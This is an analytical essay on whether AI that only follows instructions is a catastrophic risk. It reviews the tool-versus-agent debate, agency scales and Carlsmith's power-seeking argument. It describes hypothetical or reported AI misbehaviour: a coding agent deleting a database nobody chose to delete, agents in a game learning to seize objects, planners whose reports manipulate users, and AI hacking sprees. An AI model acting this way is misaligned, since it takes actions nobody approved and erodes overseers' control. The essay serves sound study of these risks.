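# Is AI that only follows instructions a catastrophic risk, or only a new weapon?

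## The claim that AI is only a weapon in human hands

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that has no aims of its own and acts only when its controller asks. The controller is the person, group or state whose instructions the system follows. A translation program fits this description, as does a chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one. Newer systems that work for hours through a long chain of steps fit it less clearly. The best-known fear about advanced AI is misalignment, which means a system pursuing ends that its controller or designer did not intend. Tool AI is free of that fault by definition, so the narrower question is whether a very capable system that only follows instructions could still cause a catastrophe, or whether it merely adds one more weapon to the conflicts humans already have.

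Many people see AI as only a new weapon. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, describes AI as "an advanced tool that should remain firmly under human control". She argues that agents act with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on themselves, which machines currently cannot do. In September 2026, after AI systems had gone on several hacking sprees that their developers did not expect, the *Los Angeles Times* commentary *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) took the same view, saying "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about."

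The most careful version of this claim comes from two essayists in *Breakthrough Journal*, who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse. They doubt that AI is close to acting on motivations of its own, and they call current systems "powerful tools". Unlike others who describe AI as a tool, they do not find the description reassuring, because "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

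### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the case out in steps. Assembled from what they and others say, it goes like this:

- **P1.** The system has no ends of its own and acts only on instruction.
- **P2.** So a human chooses every harm it does.
- **P3.** Deterrence, defence, law and the need for many helpers hold in check the harms that humans choose.
- **P4.** A system that people build as a tool stays a tool.
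- **Conclusion.** Tool AI adds to human conflict but is no catastrophic risk.

The claim that AI is only a weapon in human hands has the most vocal support. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column on the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie, argues that AI cannot decide anything because it has no mind. That position is stronger than the claim requires. A system without a mind could still pursue a goal through steps that nobody chose for it, and whether that goal counts as the system's own depends on where one draws the line between a tool and an agent.

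P2 is less obvious than it looks, because choosing an instruction is different from choosing everything that follows from it. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, writes that technology is morally neutral and that the people who invent, introduce and regulate it determine whether it does good or harm. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary similarly blames the hacking episodes on human handlers, who it says encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. That may be right, but a careless handler has not chosen the break-in, so one can blame the humans entirely and still reject P2.

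The arguments for P3 concern defence against AI-enabled attacks and the obstacles to causing human extinction. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but points out that others could use the same AI to design vaccines, and that engineered viruses are a danger even without AI. The *Los Angeles Times* piece cites Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who examined three routes to human extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate) and judged that an actor pursuing any of them would have to overcome significant constraints.

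P4 gets the least argument of the four. Margaryan says that AI *should* remain under human control. This is advice to designers and governments, and predicting that they will follow it would require separate support. She also warns that people may come to depend on these tools until their own agency shrinks, in which case they could lose control without any change in the software.

The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true. If P1 or P4 is false, the usual concerns about misalignment apply. If P3 is false, even a perfectly obedient system can lead to catastrophe.

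### Nuclear weapons are only weapons

Nuclear weapons show that something can be only a weapon and still be a catastrophic risk. A warhead has no goals of its own, does nothing until someone launches it, and will not turn into something other than a warhead. It satisfies P1 and P4 about as well as any object could, and accidents aside it satisfies P2. It is also most people's first example of a technology that could kill hundreds of millions. In 2023, well-known AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI that listed nuclear war as a risk of comparable importance.

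A defender of the argument has a decent reply: nuclear weapons are P3's great success. No state has used one in war since 1945, and deterrence is a large part of the usual explanation. That record supports a lower estimate of the probability of nuclear war, but hardly anyone concludes from it that nuclear war is not a catastrophic risk. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in September 2026, makes the general point that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that analysts should assess the two separately. Calling AI "only a weapon" doesn't establish how severe a catastrophe it could cause or how probable one is.

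The same article lists ways in which AI differs from the bomb. AI is software, it spreads through open publication, and private companies develop it, whereas wartime states built the bomb out of scarce fissile material. These differences matter for P3 because governments can guard and count fissile material, and turning it into a weapon takes a large organisation, while one person can copy a file. So even if deterrence and the need for many helpers explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused, they may not restrain the users of AI equally well.

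The answer depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. A *catastrophe* here is harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as many millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use the two terms interchangeably. The paper proposes restricting "existential" to extinction, because the public debate is mostly about extinction. The wider sense, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, also includes permanent collapse and irreversible dystopias. The wider sense is more useful for tool AI because it covers a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, which would need obedient machines but would also need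 its subjects alive.

Forecasters who estimate mass death and extinction separately give extinction a much lower probability. The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), reports an older exercise in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting and the thresholds start at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Those systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures don't deserve much trust as measurements, but they show that changing the threshold partway through an argument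 can make it seem much stronger.

The RAND study is an example of this. It is used as reassurance in the *Los Angeles Times*, but the *Breakthrough Journal* essayists report that RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because the world has too few working warheads. There are enough to kill hundreds of millions, perhaps billions. The essayists title this section "Catastrophic, Not Existential", which seems the right way to read the result. Evidence that humans would struggle to exterminate themselves doesn't support the four-premise argument's conclusion that there is no catastrophic risk at all.

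### Misuse, accident and structural risk

According to P2, every harm traces back to somebody's choice. The standard terms for testing this claim come from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is harm that the controller intends and the system helps to bring about. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it slightly more broadly, to include any unethical use, with malice as the clearest case.) An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

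"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" argues that dividing risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last link in the causal chain, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. It adds *structural risk*, which is harm that arises from the incentives and relations among many actors without any of them intending it. Its example is the European railways in 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if the account is even partly right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe while working as instructed.

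The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 shows how the categories can overlap. Commentators first blamed the vision software, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Humans made every decision that mattered, but none of them intended anyone to die.

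Later writers have modified the scheme. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse, because a negligent developer intends no harm but is still at fault. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people do call some blameworthy failures accidents, and that "structural" suggests a problem for which no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, a term it reserves for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. This distinction also answers a charge by the *Breakthrough Journal* essayists, who call the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to a model that breaks its orders. Under the definitions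 used here, the first is misuse, and only the second might be misalignment.

A defender of P2 could insist that accidents, negligence and bad incentives are all human choices in the end. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its first premise is that any existential risk from AI requires human frailty (ignorance, carelessness or vice). Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover, because reducing frailty would reduce the risk and is worth doing for other reasons. Swoboda and colleagues' counterexample to the first premise is a case where researchers work separately, none of them acting badly, and their results become dangerous in combination. The defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. But a defender who answers every counterexample this way makes the premise true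 of all technology, so we learn nothing about AI from it.

P2 faces the same difficulty and a further one. If "a human chooses every harm" means only that some human decision contributed to each harm, P2 is defensible, but P3 is no longer about the same kind of choice. Deterrence works on people who know what they are threatening to do, and a plot that needs many helpers fails when the helpers refuse. Neither restrains engineers who believe they are doing ordinary work. The law can punish negligence, but usually after the harm has happened.

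### Who believes it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Field sees two outlooks in the answers, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. The agent outlook combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

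Field found these clusters by drawing a network of the statements and linking any two whose answers correlated at .25 or more, with *p* below .05. A correlation of .25 is weak, since one answer then accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The method also groups beliefs rather than respondents, so one person can hold beliefs from both clusters. The percentages suggest that many do. In the paper's abstract, 78% of respondents agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper), while 37% agree that future AIs will be tools without goals. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them must have agreed with both.

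The sample can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 reached the last part of the survey. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Some respondents were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as self-preservation. Field reports that they were less likely than the others to expect AI to be a tool without goals (29% against 41%), and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be so, but it may equally be that people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it.

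*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a second study, first posted in December 2025, examines the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often turn to AI. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model reconciled the results. Each premise was labelled as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

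The process yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The researchers paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where their reasoning first diverged. About 40% of those points were causal claims, 26% were forecasts and only 11% were value judgements. The guests mostly agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what would lead to it.

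One underlying question in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue is whether the danger lies in human misuse or in autonomous AI. Eight speakers gave the answer this section opened with: AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the humans who misuse them. The catalogue lists this as an optimistic argument. On the pessimistic side, seven speakers feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared that it would equip people who want to do as much damage as possible. These numbers are small and come from the guests of a single podcast, and language models did the grouping. Still, the fears of these ten or so pessimists don't depend on AI going rogue, so they can accept P1 in full while doubting P3.

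## What separates a tool from an agent

The usual distinction between a tool and an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom the LessWrong wiki credits with the term "tool AI". In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that hoped to design safe artificial minds. In the part that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he complained that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent.

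As Karnofsky defines them, a tool and an agent can begin with the same calculation, using a body of data to work out which action would maximise a given parameter. The agent then executes that action. The tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, and leaves the decision to the user.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. He grants that one could describe the program's behaviour, like any behaviour, with a utility function (a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers). But the program doesn't act to raise that number, so it has no reason to trick anybody. He thinks nearly all software is like this or could be. IBM's question-answering system Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*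 as an agent, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

The argument depends on programmers being able to separate calculating the best action from executing it. Where they can, they can have the AI display the action instead. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. If so, even an AI with general intelligence could run as a tool, and people could read its proposals before anyone acted on them. Critics said that a tool would need to act in the world just to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend how to get more where that would help.

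### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). The first of his four points is that a planner that reports and a planner that acts would look much alike inside. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each one and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky counted four parts of this program that nobody knew how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying every plan, and one that explains the result. An agent needs most of the same parts, and a mistake in them would spoil a tool's advice too.

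The component that finds plans does the open-ended search. No real planner can check every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A* search, a standard route-finding method, estimates the distance still to go to decide which partial routes to extend first. Faster variants give up the guarantee of finding the best route. So the answer depends on the search method as well as the goal, though this matters little on a road map.

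The distinction matters more when nobody knows how to search for a solution. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces, but there is no perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by working out the puzzle's structure and then running code that plans in a way no human brain does. To beat humanity's best solutions, a machine would have to do original research of this kind and write its own programs. One commenter added that such a system seems much more effective and potentially much riskier than a chess program with a fixed search method.

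This weakens the separation between calculating and executing. If the calculation includes running experiments and writing code, it contains many small actions that no user has approved. A careful designer could confine these actions to a sealed computer, but a system can be called a "tool" without having that extra safeguard.

Yudkowsky next argues that humans may be unable to check what a planner reports. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, humans may have no way to check that the protein folds as predicted. Requiring the plan to be understandable forces the machine to predict how its explanation will affect the reader, and odd solutions can satisfy that requirement. Yudkowsky borrows an example from another commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way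 to get rid of a disease and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also made two less central points. He denied that overlooking tool AI was negligent, since pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good hadn't proposed it either, and he thought the field needed full-time specialists to judge which designs are safer. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking, but people notice the software that makes suggestions because they see it working.

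The two men continued the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, using as their example AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that no computer could run exactly. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, so that people could inspect and adjust it before acting on it. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, by weighing a vast set of programs whose inner workings need not match anything a human could name, and that its plans are bare motor commands. Karnofsky replied that nobody could read the raw calculations of Google Maps either, but its engineers had built a display that people understand. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison was the winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, because it blended 107 algorithms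 and was much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for explaining it, and the exchange ended there.

Karnofsky established that calculating a plan and carrying it out are different operations, and that a designer who leaves out execution gives people a chance to refuse. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that this gains something, though he admits he has made little progress in saying precisely what. He established that leaving out execution doesn't determine how the calculation works or whether anyone can understand the report. He did not show that capable planners will mislead their users, and he says himself that no particular failure is certain. Later technology has favoured his view on the narrower question of whether programmers can isolate the calculation. Nobody writes the steps inside a large neural network, so although its developers can decline to connect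 it to anything, they can't find one block that scores actions and another that reports them.

### When the report is itself an action

Armstrong (2012) extends the worry about reports in *Tools versus agents*. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. A real plan would list steps such as funding this laboratory, emailing that politician and typing these commands. It would not be labelled "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases", so the user would depend entirely on the summary to choose between plans. If a summary counts as good when people in the future will agree that it was good, then a plan that rewires their minds to agree would pass.

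Armstrong also argues that a tool searching for effective plans will discard any that people would abandon halfway, because those achieve nothing. This rules out some horrible plans, such as a list of people to kill one after another, because we would stop after the first few. But it also favours plans that we would never want to stop, or couldn't stop in time. He concludes that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

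Commenters under *Tools versus agents* seem to have found the crux. One said that the tool doesn't maximise the parameter and only reports which plans would score highest on it. Another replied that this holds as long as the score leaves out how the operators will react to seeing the plan. Once the score includes their reaction, choosing what to display means choosing how to affect them, so the report is itself an action. Google Maps ranks routes by what would happen if somebody drove them, and doesn't consider how the display affects the driver's mood. Armstrong's argument requires a system that does consider such effects. More capable advisers might, but Karnofsky's definition doesn't require them to.

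### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided strong AI into four "castes", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions. SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* briefly describes a genie as executing commands and a sovereign as an autonomous agent. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent that humans had locked in a box, or one whose goal was to answer helpfully, while his tool had no goal.

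Bostrom doubted that lacking a goal would make a tool safe. According to SuperSummary, he thought a powerful search inside a tool could discover dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour. A participant in the reading group's next session, *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, took his argument to be that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and wasn't convinced. When this participant runs a general-purpose constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions), it searches hard, but no agent seems likely to emerge partway through. That is good evidence about solvers whose designers fixed the search method in advance, but weaker evidence about a system that writes new programs as it runs.

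Genies are the hard case for the claim that AI is only a weapon. A genie satisfies P1 because it has no goals beyond the command and does nothing without one. However, it chooses and performs every step between the command and the result. People who say that AI only follows instructions usually seem to have an oracle in mind, but the description fits a genie equally well.

### Agency as a matter of degree

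Many researchers have given up looking for a single line. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between
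- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes up the findings. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the user doesn't need to say which papers are relevant, but also has no chance to. Agency requires more than working without an operator. Many factory robots do that for long periods, but they affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues say they are autonomous but don't have agency.

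None of the four characteristics involves consciousness or intention, so a system could have all of them even if Margaryan is right about what machines lack. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic doesn't shift responsibility from humans to the machine. Similarly, an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes, even if the employer didn't choose it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from zero to five on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. A self-driving Waymo car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. The early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy, and 3 for goal complexity and generality. Claude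 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that they assume has access to a browser and other software, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than people do, gets 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy, because it can only affect a Go board.

These scores are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy grid a heuristic. The grid is still useful for thinking about tools because it has a column for "mediated" environments, where a system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. A system with limited influence there gets 2, but one with comprehensive influence gets 4, the same as the Waymo car. Keeping a human between the machine and the world therefore lowers the score but doesn't guarantee a low one. The scores also depend on how a model is deployed. Connecting an unchanged model to new software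 can raise its scores, so it may be impossible to say whether a model is a tool without knowing what it is connected to.

### A causal test

Scales record how agentic a system is without explaining what makes something an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

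Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the chance is 0.3. If an experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A researcher can identify the decisions in a system, and the objectives those decisions serve, by changing how the world works and watching which behaviours change in response. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right structure under certain assumptions.

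A thermostat on its own fails the test. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the replacement would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The same is true of most systems that learn by trial and error. Their policy is fixed once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

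The test also helps clarify the dispute about reports. Google Maps would recommend another route if a road closed, but if drivers started doing the opposite of what it recommends, it wouldn't change its display in response. It adapts to the effects of driving but not to the effects of its display. Whether a chatbot is an agent is less clear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people had rewarded different answers, training would have produced a different chatbot. Under the test, the finished chatbot might not be an agent, while the chatbot and its training together might be one whose objective is the reader's approval. Seeking approval falls well short of plotting against the reader, but Karnofsky's tool wouldn't do even that, because its output doesn't depend on how anyone will receive it.

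Here, an *agent* is a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, adapting them to the effects it expects. *Autonomy* is the degree to which it acts without a human deciding or approving each step.

### Planning and the usefulness of power

Some agents, such as the mouse, are not worrying. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives three conditions that identify the dangerous kind. The system must have *advanced capability*, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It must do *agentic planning*, meaning that it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It must also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or losing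 power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo plans in this sense, but its model covers only the Go board. Thermostats and forest fires do not plan at all. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one doesn't qualify either, unless it produces the text to advance some objective. Other parts of the definition are harder for a defender of tools to accept. A system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner, because planning could help it decide which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow. A system that plans only when given a task, and has no objectives between tasks, can also qualify, because the definition requires an objective but doesn't restrict where it comes from.

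The planner doesn't have to be a single program either. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates its long-term strategy with several modules. One generates plans, another predicts earnings, a third estimates whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. No single module has the goal of raising earnings, but the combined system plans strategically to raise them. A person could take over one of the jobs as a check on the rest, but if their work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine does it.

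Strategic awareness matters because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would share some of the same means. Bostrom's list of these means, which builds on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. They help with almost any objective, so a planner that understands its situation can work out that they are useful even if nobody built in a desire for them. Carlsmith states the hypothesis for systems that meet all three of his conditions. If such a system sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that it will also, in some circumstances, seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

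His example from a real experiment is a game of hide and seek. OpenAI trained two teams in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and gave no reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the world was tiny, it is unclear how much either team planned, and the designers seem to have been looking for this sort of behaviour.

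Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and gives cases where it could fail. An AI running a power grid might wrongly send all the electricity to one of two towns during storms. That is harmful, but people can fix it if the system never considers hacking more computers or resisting repair. Training might reliably produce planners that don't consider such options. Most people also don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on how easily a machine could gain power and what restraints it had learned. He lists this part of the case among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

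The hypothesis applies, to a limited extent, to a system that takes all its goals from a controller. Resources are just as useful for an objective typed in a minute ago as for one the system has always had. Carlsmith notes that an objective can itself specify which ways of gaining power are acceptable. A controller who specifies only a result is relying on the system to have already learned which ways are acceptable.

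### Three questions in one word

Calling something a tool implies who sets the goal, who chooses the means, and who carries out the steps. A person using a hammer does all three, so there is no need to consider them separately. With AI systems, these roles can be divided between the person and the system in different ways.

| System | Who sets the end | Who chooses the means | Who carries out the steps |
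|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder, by choosing a temperature | The designer, who fixed the rule in advance | The thermostat and the heater |
| Google Maps | The driver, by entering a destination | The software ranks routes and the driver picks one | The driver |
| Chatbot with no access to other software | The user, by asking | The chatbot composes an answer and the user accepts or rejects it | The user |
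| Homing missile | The person who fires it | The missile, within the manoeuvres its designers allowed | The missile |
| Coding system on a week-long task | The user, by describing the result | The system, including sub-goals the user may never see | The system, by writing and running code |

A human chooses the ends in every row of the table, so "it only executes instructions" is true of all five systems and doesn't distinguish them. The graded accounts mostly measure the other two columns. In Chan and colleagues' account, underspecification concerns who chooses the means, and directness of impact concerns who carries out the steps. A single autonomy score, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, combines the two.

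Giving a system a goal is harder than it looks. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target. The person who fires it wants to hit a particular aircraft, but the missile follows heat, so it can hit something else while working exactly as designed. Tool AI is free of this fault by definition, but the definition doesn't help a buyer determine whether a particular system meets it.

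Whether a chatbot's user chooses the means depends largely on whether they can judge what it proposes. A user who asks for a recipe and reads it before cooking has effectively chosen the means. A user who pastes in two hundred lines of commands they cannot read has carried out the steps but hardly chosen them. This is Armstrong's point about summaries, and it applies even if the AI is not superintelligent and does not intend to deceive.

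The coding system is the hardest of the five to call a tool. It is an *instruction-following agent*, a system that plans and acts by itself but only towards ends its controller has set. Bostrom would call it a genie. Suppose a user tells it to make a company's website faster, and on the fourth day it deletes a database that it has classed as unused. The user set the end and may have approved of every result up to then, but nobody chose the deletion. P1 holds, because the system had no end except the one it was given. P2, which says that a human chooses every harm, follows only if a human also chose the means, or at least understood and approved them. A thermostat's designer did so years ago, but often nobody has when a system works alone for a week.

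## Whether a system without autonomy counts as general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Many warnings about catastrophe concern AGI. Defenders of AI tools can argue that these warnings don't apply to a system that only follows instructions, because it isn't AGI. That argument requires a definition of AGI that includes autonomy, and only some definitions do.

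Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and five families of definition. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under three other families (levels of capability, human psychological tests and efficiency of learning), and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says others still need to repeat it.

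One of the scoring criteria is whether a definition takes a clear position on autonomy. Aguilera Briones accepts either position, because a definition that accepts prompted performance is as usable as one that requires independence. If a definition doesn't address autonomy, a judge can't decide whether a system that performs brilliantly only when asked counts as general intelligence.

### Definitions that require autonomy

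The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguilera Briones rates this definition as only partly explicit, saying that it leaves its position on autonomy unstated. The rating may be fair even though the definition includes the word "autonomous", because the Charter doesn't specify whether a system that works alone for a week on somebody else's task is highly autonomous, or whether it would have to choose the task too.

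The company has also defined AGI without mentioning autonomy. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A very good question-answering system could meet that description but not the Charter's.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system far more capable than any individual person. It would perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learn efficiently, apply what it learned to new fields, and do all this without help or oversight. He uses "partial AGI" for the level below, a system that does most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy".

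Aguirre gives Tool AI a separate row in his table and uses the term more narrowly than this report does. His Tool AI comes with guaranteed control, whereas a system can follow every instruction it receives without anyone being able to guarantee that it always will.

Aguirre's definition is meant to help identify what to prohibit. The Keep the Future Human website argues that nobody should build systems combining high levels of all three properties until their security can be guaranteed, so it makes sense to include those dangerous properties in the definition. But a definition made this way identifies one dangerous class of system and can't show that systems outside that class are safe.

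### Definitions that leave it out

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human, a Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Generality is either "narrow" or "general", a division that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise as too coarse. Under this scheme, AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow AI, while the language models of about 2024 are only Emerging AGI, although they reach higher levels on some tasks.

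*Levels of AGI*, as summarized in Morris (2024), rates autonomy on a separate scale from capability. The steps above "No AI" are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it, while an agent is fully autonomous. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but people still choose which step to use. The framework classifies a system by its potential rather than its deployment, so a Superhuman AGI that its owners run strictly as a consultant is still a Superhuman AGI.

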